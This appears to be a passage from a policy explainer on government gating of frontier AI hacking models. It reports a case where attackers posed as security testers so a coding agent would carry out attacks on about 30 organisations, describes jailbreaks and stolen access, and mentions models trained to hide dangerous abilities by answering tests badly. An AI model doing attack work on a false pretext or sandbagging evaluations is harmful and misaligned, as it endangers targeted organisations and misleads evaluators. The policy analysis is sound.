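The government could reply that each additional organisation is another place from which a powerful model might leak, and that it can investigate a company in Texas more easily than one in France. This is a reasonable argument for checking foreign organisations more carefully, but it doesn't justify a rule based on nationality alone, which treats a British intelligence agency the same as an anonymous stranger.

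Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the danger to allied countries lies mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. The AI-run attacks seen so far used unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which a hospital can fix without Mythos.

Exclusion may also shorten the time the gate holds. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS. Because the US could deny others the signal in a crisis, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Countries that fear losing American models have a similar reason to build alternatives or adopt Chinese models, which the US can't switch off. But China could restrict its future models too, so relying on Chinese models gives only partial protection.

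### How do people get round a gate?

Someone may borrow or steal another person's access. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. They reportedly got in through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating. Even if a developer vets every organisation on its list, it still depends on the security of its own suppliers and those of the organisations.

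Some users lie about their purpose. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. The group then used the agent to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Attackers this skilled could probably have passed a competence test too.

Attackers can also wait until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, and no developer can prevent that alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old and predate Mythos. They also describe general ability, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill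 could be much shorter or longer.

More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. The figures below are from Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the assessment.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe kind of exploit achieved, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
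| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The size of the gap depends on the task. Kimi K3 was far behind at writing the most dangerous exploits, but it once completed a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests.

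These results don't give the delay in months. To estimate it, researchers would have to find when the best closed models first reached the same scores and repeat the comparison for several generations of models. A government deciding how long to hold back a hacking model would need that figure, and an average across general benchmarks is a poor substitute.

### What could people do with the time?

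A gate delays access at most until a comparable ungated model appears, and for less time if someone bypasses it first. Toner therefore treats such a delay as an adaptation buffer, which is useful only if people strengthen their defences before it ends.

Suppose the hospital has five months. Its nurses could easily complete the 100 hours of testing on triage drafts. The security team could replace default passwords, install overdue patches, take equipment offline if it doesn't need the internet and practise working from paper records. Five months may be too short to replace a scanner that runs on obsolete software, so the team would do better to isolate it from the rest of the network.

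Organisations with early access could also use the model to find flaws before attackers do. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If the model finds 500 flaws a month and the available programmers can fix 100, 2,000 known flaws will remain unfixed after five months. In that case, the government could do more good by paying for programmers than by approving more organisations to search.

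People outside the gate can't practise on the restricted model, but they can partly prepare by testing their systems with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. The test would reveal many of the weaknesses that a less capable attacker could exploit. It would probably miss some that Mythos could find, so passing it would provide limited reassurance.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

The cost of a gate continues for as long as legitimate users have to wait, but the protection may end sooner. A simple way to compare them is:

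net benefit = h × min(G, L) + P − b × G

Here G is how long the gate lasts, and L is the time until a comparable ungated model appears. h is the harm the gate prevents each month, and b is the benefit legitimate users lose each month. P is the later harm that people prevent by preparing during the delay.

For example, if a gate lasts 12 months but an ungated equivalent appears after five, the gate prevents harm for five months and imposes a burden for 12. If nobody prepares, the gate is worthwhile only if h is more than 2.4 times b. Opening it at five months would avoid the other seven months of burden without reducing protection. In practice, protection will decline more gradually, because an open-weight model may be harder to run or less reliable.

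The dispute over Fable 5 is largely about L. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do everything the Amazon technique unlocked, L was zero for those abilities and the withdrawal prevented almost no harm. If the technique unlocked much of what Mythos can do, L may have been several months, and withdrawing Fable 5 for 19 days may have been justified.

None of the other quantities has a reliable public measurement either. Estimating h requires knowing how many attacks the restricted models would have helped with, and how many of those the attackers carried out by other means. Estimating b requires knowing what the excluded users would have achieved, including the flaws defenders would have found and fixed. No government or developer has published such figures for June, or shown how much safer the approved organisations became.

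Some harms are easier to see. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when it withdrew the model, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. After Fable 5 came back, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Developers can count such refusals, but they also need to know how much time each one wastes. A restriction can also send legitimate users to a product with no gate, as happened with Hugging Face during the July attack.

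### Should the criteria be public?

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June directive because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. It adds that, given the government's earlier disputes with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell a safety decision from an attempt to punish the company. Published criteria would make such abuse easier to detect and would tell rejected applicants what to improve. A readiness gate especially needs them, because applicants have to know the standard to prepare for it.

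An appeal would let applicants correct mistakes like those Daybreak users have complained about. Under US free speech law, officials who require a permit before someone publishes generally have to apply clear standards, decide promptly and let a court review refusals. Courts haven't settled how far that law protects AI models, but an access programme could adopt the same rules voluntarily. Lavinda recommends that universities do something similar by naming who decides, what evidence they need, how long they should take and where to appeal.

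There are also good reasons for secrecy. If the government had published the full details of a working jailbreak, it would have taught the method to anyone who read them. Developers who know the exact test questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer, or to hide a dangerous ability by answering badly. Officials may also reject an applicant because of intelligence about particular hackers, and explaining the rejection could reveal how they got it.

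These reasons don't require the government to hide everything. The Next Web reports that the August framework combines classified benchmarks with undisclosed thresholds, so companies can't publicly challenge a result. But AISI and CAISI published Kimi K3's scores in July, which shows that governments can report a model's capabilities without releasing attack code.

Anthropic has proposed public criteria for judging jailbreaks and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors would consider how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak would score low if weaker public models could already do the same thing. That test would have focused the argument over Fable 5 on a comparison with weaker models, which independent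 testers could check.

An access programme could work like an ordinary exam, where candidates know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. It would publish what applicants must prove, tell each rejected applicant the main reason, and let an independent reviewer with security clearance see any secret evidence. The hospital's test already works this way, since nurses know they must catch nine out of ten wrong drafts but not which drafts are wrong.

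The reviewer would also have to work quickly. If a comparable open-weight model is likely in five months, a two-month appeal uses up 40% of the time in which access would give a defender an advantage. An applicant under attack can't wait that long, so the programme should offer temporary, closely monitored access during the review.
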